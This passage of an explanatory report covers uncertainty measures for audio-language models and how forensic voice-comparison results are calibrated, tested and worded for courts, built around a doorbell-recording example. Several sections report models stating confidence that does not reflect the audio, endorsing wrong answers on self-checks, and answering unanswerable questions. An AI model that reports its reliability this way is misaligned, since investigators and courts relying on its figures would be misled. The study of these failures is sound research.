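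Nesterenko and colleagues, however, found nothing useful in the parts of the model's state that correspond to the audio. Their classifier worked from the end of the prompt, where the model had combined the sound with the question. This is probably because they were looking for a different failure. Noise damages the recording, so the encoder can register it. A clear recording that doesn't mention the answer seems normal until the model compares it with the question. A system that checks only audio quality will therefore miss some unanswerable questions.

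### Comparing the answer with and without the evidence

None of these methods shows whether a confident answer depends on the recording. A developer can test this by removing the evidence and seeing what changes, as Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) did for images in *VAUQ*. They found that the usual measures performed much worse when a picture contradicted common expectations, since a model can be confident about what such a scene normally contains without using the picture. Entropy's performance fell by 40.9%.

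Their remedy is to hide the parts of the image that received most of the model's attention while it was answering, and see how much its entropy rises:

score = H(full image) − α × [H(masked image) − H(full image)]

H is entropy and α sets the weight of the comparison. A higher score means more doubt. If hiding the key regions makes no difference, the answer probably didn't come from them, so the score stays high. Averaging the published results for four models on four datasets gives an AUROC of 0.74 for this method, 0.67 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for verbalised confidence.

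Grace and Wang adapted the formula to sound by replacing the whole clip with silence, and set α to 0.5. Suppose the model hears the doorbell recording and gives the four options probabilities of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, for an entropy of 0.71. If silence produces an even split, the score is 0.71 − 0.5 × (1.39 − 0.71), or 0.37. If silence produces the same probabilities as the recording, including 80% for a gunshot, the score stays at 0.71. That is nearly twice as high, although the model is equally confident about the recording in both cases.

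In practice, this did not improve on the simplest measure, first-token probability. Its average AUROC was about 0.73, compared with 0.740 for first-token probability. A second version multiplies the probability of the chosen option by the amount the sound adds to it. This version was worse overall but better on SAKURA, a benchmark of single-step and multi-step questions about sounds, where it averaged 0.77 compared with 0.72 for first-token probability.

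Silence is also an imperfect substitute for no recording. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* that a silent clip can disturb a model's output, so they left the audio out entirely.

### Why two audio studies rank the methods differently

Kuan and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of these measures for audio-language models. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 on six benchmarks. On the four benchmarks that test general understanding, semantic entropy and P(True) clearly beat the measures based on token probabilities. Five months later, Grace and Wang tested four models on five benchmarks and found that first-token probability performed best, with a mean AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.708 for discrete semantic entropy over ten answers.

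The studies share two models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Audio Flamingo 3, and four general benchmarks: MMAU, MMAR, MMSU and SAKURA. The table averages the AUROCs that each study published for the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

| Measure | Kuan and colleagues | Grace and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | not tested | 0.79 |
| First-token entropy | not tested | 0.79 |
| Entropy compared with silence | not tested | 0.79 |
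| Semantic entropy, weighted by answer probability | 0.76 | not tested |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is right | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Predictive entropy per token | 0.64 | not tested |
| Predictive entropy of whole answers | 0.63 | not tested |

Where both studies measured discrete semantic entropy, their results nearly agree. Their rankings differ mainly because they use "token-level" for different measures. Kuan and colleagues used the probabilities of whole sampled answers, which include all the uncertainty about wording. Grace and Wang told the models to write the option letter first and looked only at that token. Kuan and colleagues never tested this measure, so their results do not contradict Grace and Wang's findings about it.

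Grace and Wang say they followed the earlier study's method for self-checking, but their result was much worse. Their formula may be part of the reason, since it uses the probability of an affirmative reply without comparing it with the probability of a negative one. The scores also varied widely between models. On AQUA-Bench, which includes questions with no correct option, asking the model whether the audio supported its answer gave an AUROC of 0.910 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 0.270 for Phi-4-multimodal. A score that far below 0.5 means that the model usually endorsed its wrong answers more strongly than its right ones. Anyone who plans to rely on self-checking should first test it on the model they will use.

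First-token probability works only when someone supplies the options. An investigator who asks "What was that bang?" gets a sentence that may well begin with "The", and the probability of that word is a poor measure of how sure the model is about the sound. When Grace and Wang removed the options from four of the benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. The best measures were then semantic entropy (0.697) and the entropy of the single most uncertain token in the answer (0.694). The second takes far less computation because it needs only one answer.

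A confidence score with an AUROC of 0.74 is useful for deciding what to check but a weak basis for trusting any particular answer, because many wrong answers still have high confidence.

### What happens to confidence without the audio

When Grace and Wang removed the audio and left only the questions and options, accuracy fell by 17.8 points, but mean first-token entropy rose by only 0.016.

That rise is larger than it looks because Grace and Wang divided entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so a score of 1 would mean an even spread over every token the model can write. With a typical vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an even split between four options scores only about 0.12. The models averaged about 0.058 with the audio and 0.075 without it, an increase of more than a quarter. Discrete semantic entropy rose by about the same proportion, from 0.54 to 0.67. In natural logarithms,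 that is roughly the difference between ten answers splitting eight to two and six to four.

Without the audio, the models became less confident, but not by enough. If guessing would be right about 25% of the time, they lost more than half of their accuracy advantage over guessing. Their entropy rose only a little over a quarter of the way from its level with the audio to that of an even split across the options. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Much of the models' confidence must have come from the questions and options, because they had no other information.

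Confidence also became worse at identifying errors. The mean AUROC of first-token probability fell by 0.108, to about 0.63. This is still above chance, which is worrying because it shows that a confidence score can predict errors fairly well without any sound. Some questions are easier than others to answer from the text. Foo and colleagues cite an MMAU question about the source of "the moo sound", which a model can answer confidently and correctly without hearing the cow.

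The size of this effect depends on the benchmark. On MMAU, first-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.728 without the audio, higher than its 0.700 on MMAR with the audio. On SAKURA, removing the audio lowered it from 0.722 to 0.549, close to chance. A developer who tests a confidence score only on a benchmark like MMAU could therefore conclude that the score reflects what the model heard when it mostly reflects how easy the question is. Accuracy has the same weakness. Foo and colleagues found that eight models kept on average 60% to 72% of their scores across three benchmarks without any audio. On MMAU-Pro, a larger benchmark, accuracy on questions about sounds fell only from 44.5% to 41.6%.

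Grace and Wang conclude, more favourably, that uncertainty depends much more on the audio than on the question. Removing the question while keeping the audio and options reduced accuracy by only 3.5 points and the AUROC of first-token probability by 0.010. This is good evidence that the scores respond to sound. But the options are also text, and they stayed in place in both tests. A model choosing between "a dog barking" and "a car horn" hardly needs the question. The experiment therefore shows that the question matters little when the options are present, but not that text in general matters little.

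The investigator can run the same check on the doorbell recording. Suppose the prompt mentions that a man was shot at this address, and the model puts the probability of a gunshot at 80%. If it still gives 80% without the recording, the report should not present that figure as the strength of the audio evidence. If the figure falls to 25%, the recording did change the answer, though possibly in the wrong direction.

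### Graded belief from sound, image and text together

Investigators often have more than one kind of evidence, such as a video with sound and a caption, and they may want a probability instead of a choice from a list. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) presents a task for this, called UMUI. A model receives a recording, a video, a text or a combination, and must give the probability that a statement such as "the earthquake caused severe damage" is true. Four annotators gave their own probabilities for statements about videos on ten topics.

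Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters, using a method they call CLUE. Human probabilities were too expensive to collect for training, so a larger model judged each statement five times and the average became the label. CLUE then adds 100 special tokens to the model's vocabulary, each standing for a level of confidence, and takes their weighted average:

probability = Σ (confidence level × probability of its token)

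If the tokens for 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the weighted average is 0.67. A model that writes its confidence as ordinary text would probably write "0.6".

On sound alone, the mean squared difference from the annotators' probabilities was 0.084 for this version of CLUE and 0.034 for a version that wrote the number as text. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which had no such training, scored 0.143. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.499 and Qwen2-Audio 0.626, both worse than answering "50%" every time, which can never score above 0.25. With sound and video together, CLUE scored 0.079, roughly half Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score, but its typical error was still about 28 percentage points.

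These results show that a small model can learn to give graded answers from mixed evidence, but the answers it learned to match were human opinions. A model that matches four annotators will repeat their mistakes about what a recording shows. Its answers are also posterior probabilities, so they depend on the mix of true and false statements in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each, the error on sound and video was 0.079. With 6.5 false statements for every true one, the error rose to 0.103 and the predictions shifted downwards.

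### Training models to state their uncertainty

Showing a model its own uncertainty score does not improve its answers. When Grace and Wang gave models their previous answer and a numerical score and asked them to revise it, accuracy fell by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points. Asking the models to reason first increased the loss to as much as 23.6 points. Kuan and colleagues instead used the score to decide when a model should describe the audio and reason step by step, which helped only where such reasoning already did. This raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on MMAU from 71% to 76%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models on MMAR.

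Developers can instead train a model to state its uncertainty. A common approach rewards it for being right and penalises the squared error of its confidence:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model earns the highest average reward when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is right 70% of the time on some type of question, saying "70%" earns an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for saying "100%".

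Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with an equivalent reward on factual text questions. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 38.3 to 4.9 percentage points. The share of the model's errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. They also trained a model to insert a marker whenever a step in its reasoning seemed doubtful, which could show an overseer where to look.

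Such training can fix calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three text models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of answers before training. A model learns only from the answers it tries, so one that rarely outputs "20%" gets little chance to learn when that figure is right. A trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its confidence was only 9.7% lower. To remedy this, they teach the model to use the whole range of confidence levels before this training, with examples in which low figures are as common as high ones.

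For images, a single confidence figure may not show whether the model misread the picture or reasoned badly about it. Xiao and colleagues trained models to state separate confidences for seeing and reasoning, then combined them with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure. If confidence is 20% in seeing and 90% in reasoning, the harmonic mean is 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. There were no labels for whether the model saw each picture correctly, so the training used two substitute signs that confidence in seeing should be high: the model's description changes when most of the image is hidden, and its token entropy is low. Across 13 benchmarks, the average calibration error of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 42.1 to 9.8 percentage points, and its AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. *SAVOR* (2026) and *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement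 Learning* (2026) also aim to tie confidence to the visual evidence.

The separate figures may not measure what their labels suggest. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) took the model that Xiao and colleagues had trained and replaced its written description of the image with a different one. The model's confidence hardly changed in 82% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the original model. This result alone is limited evidence, because the model still had the image and could have based its confidence on that. But confidence also hardly changed in 78% to 89% of cases when they replaced the answer, even though confidence in an answer should depend on what the answer is. The training clearly made the numbers better at predicting errors, but they do not reliably show which step went wrong, so a report should not tell the reader "the model saw this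 clearly but is unsure what it means" based on these numbers alone.

This kind of training is less advanced for audio models. *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model* (2025) describes both prompting and training them to say "I don't know". Prompting alone has limited effect. When Nesterenko and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio it could decline to answer, it still answered 69.8% of unanswerable questions about human-read recordings, down from 94.0%.

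### What is known about current frontier models

Kuan and colleagues and Grace and Wang measured uncertainty only in open-weight models with at most about 11 billion parameters. Researchers use such models partly because their token probabilities and internal states are accessible. Frontier models are far more capable and may be better at recognising unclear audio, but results from small models cannot show whether they are.

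A limited search found little published by frontier developers about audio or visual uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists speaker identification and "ungrounded inference" among the audio risks the company evaluated. For its later GPT-Live models, OpenAI reports that testers tried to elicit speaker identification and used audio-specific perturbations. These tests can show whether a model answers when it should refuse, but a decision maker also needs to know how often the model is right about a noisy recording when it reports 90% confidence.

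Outside researchers have measured the stated confidence of commercial language models, with mixed results. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors of up to 44% in five of them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several scored worse than a calibrated random guesser would on a combined measure of accuracy and confidence.

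Someone who uses a frontier model through an ordinary interface may not have access to its token probabilities, but can still ask the same question several times with and without the recording. Ten answers with the doorbell clip and ten without it would show whether the model's answer is stable and whether the clip affects it, but not whether the answer is right.

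## Calibrating the score and testing it under realistic conditions

Asking a model the same question ten times shows whether its answer is stable. To learn how strongly the answer supports a match, the developer has to run the system on pairs of recordings whose speakers are already known. Some of these pairs are used to develop a way to convert raw scores into likelihood ratios, and pairs from other speakers are used to check whether the ratios are accurate.

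### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Suppose a speaker-recognition program scores each pair of recordings from 0 to 100, and the doorbell clip and the suspect's interview score 65. To interpret that score, we need to know how often same-speaker pairs and different-speaker pairs score about 65. The developer therefore scores many pairs of each kind and fits a curve to each set of scores. In this invented example, both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 70 for same-speaker pairs and 40 for different-speaker pairs. At 65, the same-speaker curve has a height of 0.0352 and the different-speaker curve 0.00175. Dividing the first height by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 20.

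When both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the logarithm of the ratio rises in a straight line with the score:

ln(likelihood ratio) = 0.3 × score − 16.5

Developers often fit this line by logistic regression, without drawing the curves. Its constant or its slope can be wrong. If the constant is too high, every ratio is too high, which favours a match. If the slope is too steep, every ratio is too far from 1, whether above or below it. In *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021) call these errors shift and scaling, and recommend that every voice-comparison system end with a calibration model that corrects them.

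The score can also come from an audio-language model's output, such as its stated confidence or the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". If the model outputs "90%" about as often for different speakers as for the same speaker, the fitted slope will be close to zero and every ratio close to 1, which shows that the model's confidence contains almost no information about who is speaking.

Calibration cannot add information that the score lacks. A score that measures only similarity ignores how common the shared features are, so two equally similar pairs get the same likelihood ratio even if one pair shares a rare speech defect. Morrison and colleagues therefore want scores that also reflect how typical the voices are. E3FS3, the system that Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) tested in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, produces such a score. A neural network turns each recording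 into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and a statistical transformation reduces the effect of differences between the recordings. A model of how voices vary within and between speakers then computes a rough likelihood ratio, which is calibrated with logistic regression.

### What changes with the population and the recording

The conversion is valid only for the kinds of speakers and recordings used to build it. The table continues the invented example. The score is 65 in every row, and both curves still have a standard deviation of 10.

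| Pairs used for calibration | Centre of same-speaker scores | Centre of different-speaker scores | Ratio for a score of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, clear recordings of men from all over Britain | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| Long, clear recordings of men with the suspect's accent | 70 | 45 | 6.5 |
| Four noisy seconds against a clear interview, men with the suspect's accent | 60 | 50 | 2.7 |

Men with the same accent sound more alike, so two different speakers are more likely to get a high score. Short and noisy recordings contain less information about the voice, so the score curves for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs move closer together. A developer who calibrated on the first set and applied the result to the doorbell clip would report a ratio more than seven times too high.

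Morrison and colleagues' conditions include more than noise and length. People sound different when they whisper, shout over traffic, have a cold or disguise their voices. Distance from the microphone, echo, the telephone line and file compression change the recording. Two recordings of one person also differ more when they are made years apart. The calibration pairs also have to reproduce the mismatch between the two recordings in the case. For the doorbell clip, one recording in each pair should be a few seconds of speech through a similar doorbell in wind, and the other should be a police interview from another day.

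A public test set called forensic_eval_01 shows how much work realistic testing takes. It copies the conditions of a real Australian case, in which one recording was a landline call with a babble of voices in the background and the other was an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. Its test portion has 223 recordings of 61 men, made in sessions about a week or more apart.

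Shorter recordings can raise error rates sharply. Basu and colleagues cite an experiment in which an older type of speaker-recognition system had an equal error rate of 7% with 20 seconds from each recording and 23% with five seconds, which is one second longer than the clip at the door.

The test needs speakers whose voices were not used in training or calibration, because the system will do better on voices it has already processed. A laboratory can easily arrange this for its own program, but it is harder for a general audio-language model, whose developer may have trained it on enormous amounts of speech from the internet. That speech may well include the celebrity clips that are convenient for testing. New recordings of volunteers avoid this problem.

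### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Once the system produces ratios for a new set of known pairs, the developer needs to score them. An error rate treats a wrong ratio of 2 and a wrong ratio of 2,000 as the same mistake, although the second could do far more damage in a trial. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, penalises a wrong answer more heavily when the stated evidence is stronger:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

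LR is the likelihood ratio the system gave. The formula can be derived by imagining a reader who starts at even odds and accepts this ratio. The penalty in each case is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability this reader would then give to the truth. A ratio of 1 leaves the reader at 50%, which gives a penalty of exactly 1, so a system that always answers "no information" has a Cllr of 1.

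Suppose a test has only four pairs.

| True answer | Ratio given | Probability given to the truth at even odds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 100 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Same speaker | 10 | 91% | 0.14 |
| Different speakers | 0.1 | 91% | 0.14 |
| Different speakers | 5 | 17% | 2.58 |

The average cost is 0.076 for the same-speaker pairs and 1.361 for the different-speaker pairs. Half their sum gives a Cllr of 0.72, so using the system is better than ignoring it, despite its error on the last pair. If that last ratio had been 50 instead of 5, the reader would have given the truth a probability of only 2%, and the cost of that pair would have been 5.67. The Cllr would then have risen to 1.49, meaning that a reader would on average be better off ignoring the system, even though it made the same number of errors.

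Good calibration can fix a system that fails on this measure. In Morrison and colleagues' example using artificial data, calibration lowered a system's Cllr from 1.068 to 0.698 without changing its ability to tell speakers apart. Harder recordings raise Cllr even when calibration is good. E3FS3 had a Cllr of 0.21 on the full recordings in forensic_eval_01, which last 46 and 126 seconds, and 0.42 on a smaller set cut to about 15 seconds each.

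Because Cllr is an average, it can hide a consistent bias. Morrison and colleagues recommend publishing it with a Tippett plot, which has two curves. One shows the share of same-speaker pairs that scored at or below each ratio, and the other shows the share of different-speaker pairs that scored at or above it. In a well-calibrated system, the curves cross near a ratio of 1. If they cross at 10, the system's ratios are probably biased towards a match.

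### How test size limits the claim

Suppose a system answers only "match" or "no match", and in 200 independent trials with different speakers it never wrongly reports a match. Its true false-match rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is about 1.5%, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no false matches in 200 such trials (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The likelihood ratio for a reported match is the rate of correct matches divided by the rate of false ones. Even if the system finds every true match, the test can support a ratio of at most 100% ÷ 1.5%, or about 67. If it finds only 80%, the limit is about 54. The true ratio might be far higher, but nobody has shown that it is.

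| Different-speaker trials without a false match | 95% upper bound on the false-match rate | Highest ratio the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 7 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 67 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

One false match in 200 trials would raise the upper bound to about 2.4% and lower the limit to about 43.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, and in voice testing they seldom are. The forensic_eval_01 protocol has 9,720 different-speaker comparisons, but they all involve the same 61 men. If none of these men sounds like the suspect's cousin, thousands more comparisons among them won't show whether the system would mistake the cousin for the suspect. A test report should therefore give the number of speakers as well as the number of comparisons.

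A system with graded scores can produce ratios much higher than 67 from 200 trials, but those ratios depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In the first row of the earlier example, a score of 90 gives a ratio of about 36,000, but the highest score among 200 different-speaker pairs would probably be under 70. That ratio therefore depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its bell shape far beyond any tested pair.

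Morrison and colleagues suggest comparing the ratio in a case with the range of ratios found in the test. If the test ratios ran from 1/1,000 to 100, a ratio of 10,000 in the case is suspicious and probably reflects a mistake, such as using the wrong population. The test supports a ratio within its range, and one just beyond it is reasonable. In the trial of E3FS3 on 15-second clips, the ratios for same-speaker pairs reached about 750. If that system reported a ratio of 50,000 for the doorbell clip, which is much shorter and noisier, the result would need a very good explanation.

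### The 2021 consensus

The recommendations of Morrison and colleagues came out of a two-day meeting in the Netherlands in 2019 and almost a year of drafting. The 13 contributors included researchers, forensic practitioners and people with legal expertise. They set out to establish how courts and lawyers should decide whether a system is good enough to use in a particular case.

The most demanding recommendation in the consensus is that practitioners should not run the comparison if they can't find or create test data sufficiently like the case, or if their results turn out to be miscalibrated. A company that offers an audio-language model to the public would find this hard to follow, because the model will answer a question about any recording. Another part of the product would have to measure the recording's length, noise and compression and withhold the ratio if no test covers them. The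 consensus allows testing in advance across a range of expected conditions, which is the only practical approach at scale.

The pass mark, by contrast, is lenient. Morrison and colleagues accept any well-calibrated system with a Cllr below 1, even if most of its ratios are close to 1. They point out that five independent findings with a ratio of 3 each combine to give a ratio of 243, so discarding each one as too weak would lose strong evidence. This reasoning is sound if the Cllr is accurate. But a small test can easily give 0.95 for a system whose true value is 1.05, and the consensus doesn't require a margin for that error.

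It also relies heavily on the practitioner's judgement of whether the test data are close enough to the case. The practitioner has to tell the court that this judgement is subjective and give the reasons for it. Morrison and colleagues defend this by arguing that a judgement made before the comparison is much less open to bias than one about the result. That is a real advantage, and a second expert can review the choice, though this doesn't help a defendant who has no second expert.

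### Testing human experts

The consensus covers systems that output numbers. In Britain, people do most voice comparison by listening closely, measuring features such as pitch and vowels, and forming an opinion. The Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales requires them to validate their methods, but they have struggled to agree on how.

One proposal was to test the analysis of each feature separately. Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, reject this as unworkable. Even measuring pitch requires an analyst to decide whether the recording is good enough, which stretches of speech are comparable, and what software and settings to use. Many of the measurements are estimates with no true value to check them against, and someone would still have to test how the analyst combines them. They conclude that the method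 can't be separated from the analyst, so validation should test whether the analyst reaches the right conclusion on recordings with known answers.

They are right about this, and it puts their position closer to the consensus than the dispute suggests, since both sides test the whole process from recordings to conclusion. The remaining difficulty is running enough tests. Kirchhübel and colleagues, two of whom work for a small provider of voice analysis, counted about five sole practitioners in the UK and one company with four analysts. Such small practices can't easily spend months on practice cases. An analyst who completes 20 different-speaker tests without a false match has done well, but the results alone support a ratio of no more than about 7. Support for a higher ratio has to come from research on the features or from the analyst's experience, and a report should make that clear.

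As with human analysts, a test of one audio-language model setup is weak evidence about another, because the model's answer depends on the combination of model version, prompt and settings. If the provider updates the model, the developer needs to test it again. But software can process thousands of pairs overnight, so its developer has much less excuse for a small test than someone testing a human analyst.

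### Courtroom listeners against software

In common-law countries, expert testimony is admissible only if it can help judges or jurors do something they couldn't do as well on their own. So courts, as well as scientists, need to know whether a system is more accurate than a person who just listens to the recordings.

Courts have often assumed that judges and jurors can compare voices by listening. In *US v Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal court in Puerto Rico excluded expert voice comparison partly because the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices itself. In *R v Flynn & St John*, experts had said the covert recordings were too poor for them to analyse, yet the Court of Appeal suggested that jurors might still make the comparison with suitable guidance. In *R v Dunstan*, at a 2018 appeal hearing in Ontario, a lawyer asked Geoffrey Morrison, who was presenting the output of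 an automatic system, why the judge couldn't just listen and decide.

Basu and colleagues designed an experiment to answer that lawyer. They took 61 pairs of recordings from forensic_eval_01, 31 from the same speaker and 30 from different speakers, and cut each recording to about 15 seconds. Their listeners all had degrees, as a judge would. After exclusions, 53 were familiar with Australian English, 61 were North Americans who knew the language but not the accent well, and 55 were Spanish speakers. Each listener could replay the recordings and then stated how many times more likely the voices' properties were if the speakers were the same than if they were different, or the reverse. A separate group of North Americans also received the ratio from E3FS3 and an explanation of its test results. Because the listeners and the software evaluated the same recordings and gave the same kind of answer,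 their Cllr values are directly comparable. A judge would have to score below the software's 0.42 to outperform it.

Earlier experiments suggest that few people would outperform an automatic system at comparing voices. Basu and colleagues describe one by Vincent Hughes and others, with British listeners and a standard southern English accent, in which the best way of pooling the listeners' answers gave a Cllr of 0.69 (lower is better). A system like E3FS3 scored 0.26. Its equal error rate was 4%, while individual listeners' rates ranged from 13% to 67%, and those who said they knew the accent well did no better. In another study, which used deliberately difficult pairs assembled by NIST, pooled listeners had a Cllr of 1 even after calibration, meaning that their answers provided no useful information. Individuals also differed in how readily they heard a match. On the same kind of material,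 one listener wrongly matched 10% of different-speaker pairs and another wrongly matched 97%.

Letting people adjust the software's answer may not help. In another study that Basu and colleagues review, ten listeners who knew a speaker-recognition system well heard each pair of recordings and received the system's score. Only one of the ten made fewer errors than the system alone.

This evidence has limits. In one study, lay listeners did better than an older type of system on recordings shorter than about ten seconds. Newer systems handle short clips better, but a four-second recording made in wind is harder than anything in these experiments. Trained phoneticians have also done as well as or better than older automatic systems. The software that did better than listeners was built to recognise speakers, whereas the off-the-shelf audio-language models that Thebaud and colleagues tested,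 on different recordings, had error rates much closer to those of ordinary listeners than to those of dedicated systems. A court's good reason to prefer a validated system to its own ears therefore does not extend to a chatbot.

### What courts ask for

English courts may consider the quality of an expert's data and the validity of the methods when they decide whether to admit an opinion. The validation report that Morrison and colleagues recommend would have to describe and justify the group of comparison speakers, which would answer one of the Court of Appeal's objections to the speaker-recognition program in *R v Slade*. According to Kirchhübel and colleagues, only analysis by a human expert was still admissible in the UK as of January 2023, although software is easier to test.

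A US federal court in New York held a hearing in *US v Ahmed* (2015) on whether to admit testimony from an automatic system. The defendants pleaded guilty before the judge ruled, so the case shows what lawyers may dispute but not what a court will accept.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It covers an expert who uses AI, but it may not cover a police officer who runs two clips through a program and reports the result. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to machine output that a party offers without an expert. According to the law firm Proskauer, the advisory committee that drafts the evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

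Commenters disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it. The committee's chair, Jesse Furman (2026), describes its response in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, because most commenters thought the older term was too broad. It ordinarily requires an expert, but lets a court rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances, such as when convincing validation tests show a low error rate. The accompanying note says judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note says courts should usually exclude the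 evidence, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that it rarely errs.

These are close to the requirements in the 2021 consensus, and they would exclude a general audio-language model that nobody has tested on recordings like those in the case. But "a low rate of error" is a weaker standard than it sounds. A system with a false-match rate of 1% correctly rejects 99% of different-speaker pairs, yet a match from it supports a likelihood ratio of at most 100. The draft would be more useful if its note also covered whether the tests support the strength of the particular claim.

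The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance the rule. The revised text would need a new round of public comment, and the committee wanted technical experts to examine it first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October in Boston (PRIA, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*, 2026) and planned a symposium that month on whether the rule is needed. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from LCJ, a US group that campaigns on civil litigation rules, urged the committee to ask whether opponents can properly test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. A search in early December 2026 found no official record of the outcome. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials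 as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

The symposium was also to consider a separate draft rule on deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had handled a case in which evidence was challenged as a deepfake. Deepfaked evidence matters for voice comparison even if it is still rare, because a ratio that compares the suspect with other local men doesn't account for a synthetic copy of the suspect's voice. A good copy would score about the same as his real voice, so the voice evidence could hardly distinguish between them.

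Neither the consensus nor Rule 707 would protect the suspect in the doorbell case when the investigator first uploads the recordings. The consensus excludes investigative uses, and the rule would apply only to evidence a party offers at trial. An untested score could still lead the police to search the suspect's house or lead him to plead guilty, and a court might never examine it.

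## Choosing between words and numbers

Once testing has produced a likelihood ratio worth reporting, the report can give it as a number (such as 150), a phrase (such as "moderately strong support"), or both. Forensic organisations have drawn up verbal scales that assign a phrase to each range of ratios, but the scales conflict with one another.

### One phrase, several ranges

The main European scale comes from the *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) by ENFSI, a network of European forensic laboratories. The scale has two wordings for each range. ENFSI presents it as an illustration and lets laboratories choose other terms, but wants each laboratory to use one scale for every kind of evidence. The table compares the ENFSI scale with the one in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies in England and Wales.

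| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI, support wording | ENFSI, probability wording | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No support either way | No assistance | No more probable (up to about 3) |
| 2–10 | Weak support | Slightly more probable | Slightly more probable (from about 3) |
| 10–100 | Moderate support | More probable | More probable |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong support | Appreciably more probable | Much more probable |
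| 1,000–10,000 | Strong support | Much more probable | Very much more probable |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong support | Far more probable | No phrase |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support | Exceedingly more probable | No phrase |

"Much more probable" means a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 on ENFSI's scale and between 100 and 1,000 on the Regulator's. A detective who read a report with the wrong scale in mind would usually misjudge the ratio by a factor of about ten.

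The meaning of "strong support" also varies. For SWGDAM (2025), a group of DNA specialists that advises the FBI, it means a ratio of at least 10,000 and less than 1,000,000, a range that ENFSI calls "very strong". The meaning has also changed over time. Xu and Vinci (2023), in *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It*, reproduce a 1998 scale in which "strong support" began just above 100 and a 2000 scale in which it began just above 1,000. They link the more cautious scales to DNA typing, which had begun to produce much larger ratios. A voice comparison with a ratio of 500 rated only "moderately strong" on the 2000 scale, although the evidence was as good as it had been in 1998.

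Each scale assigns a range to a phrase by definition, so no experiment could show which range is right. A reader therefore needs to see the scale as well as the phrase, and both SWGDAM and the Regulator recommend including the whole scale in the report.

### Support for a hypothesis or probability of the evidence

ENFSI treats its two wordings as alternatives. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, argue that only the second expresses a likelihood ratio. Here are both wordings for the doorbell case:

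- The recordings provide strong support for the suspect being the speaker rather than another local man.
- The recordings are much more probable if the suspect is the speaker than if another local man is.

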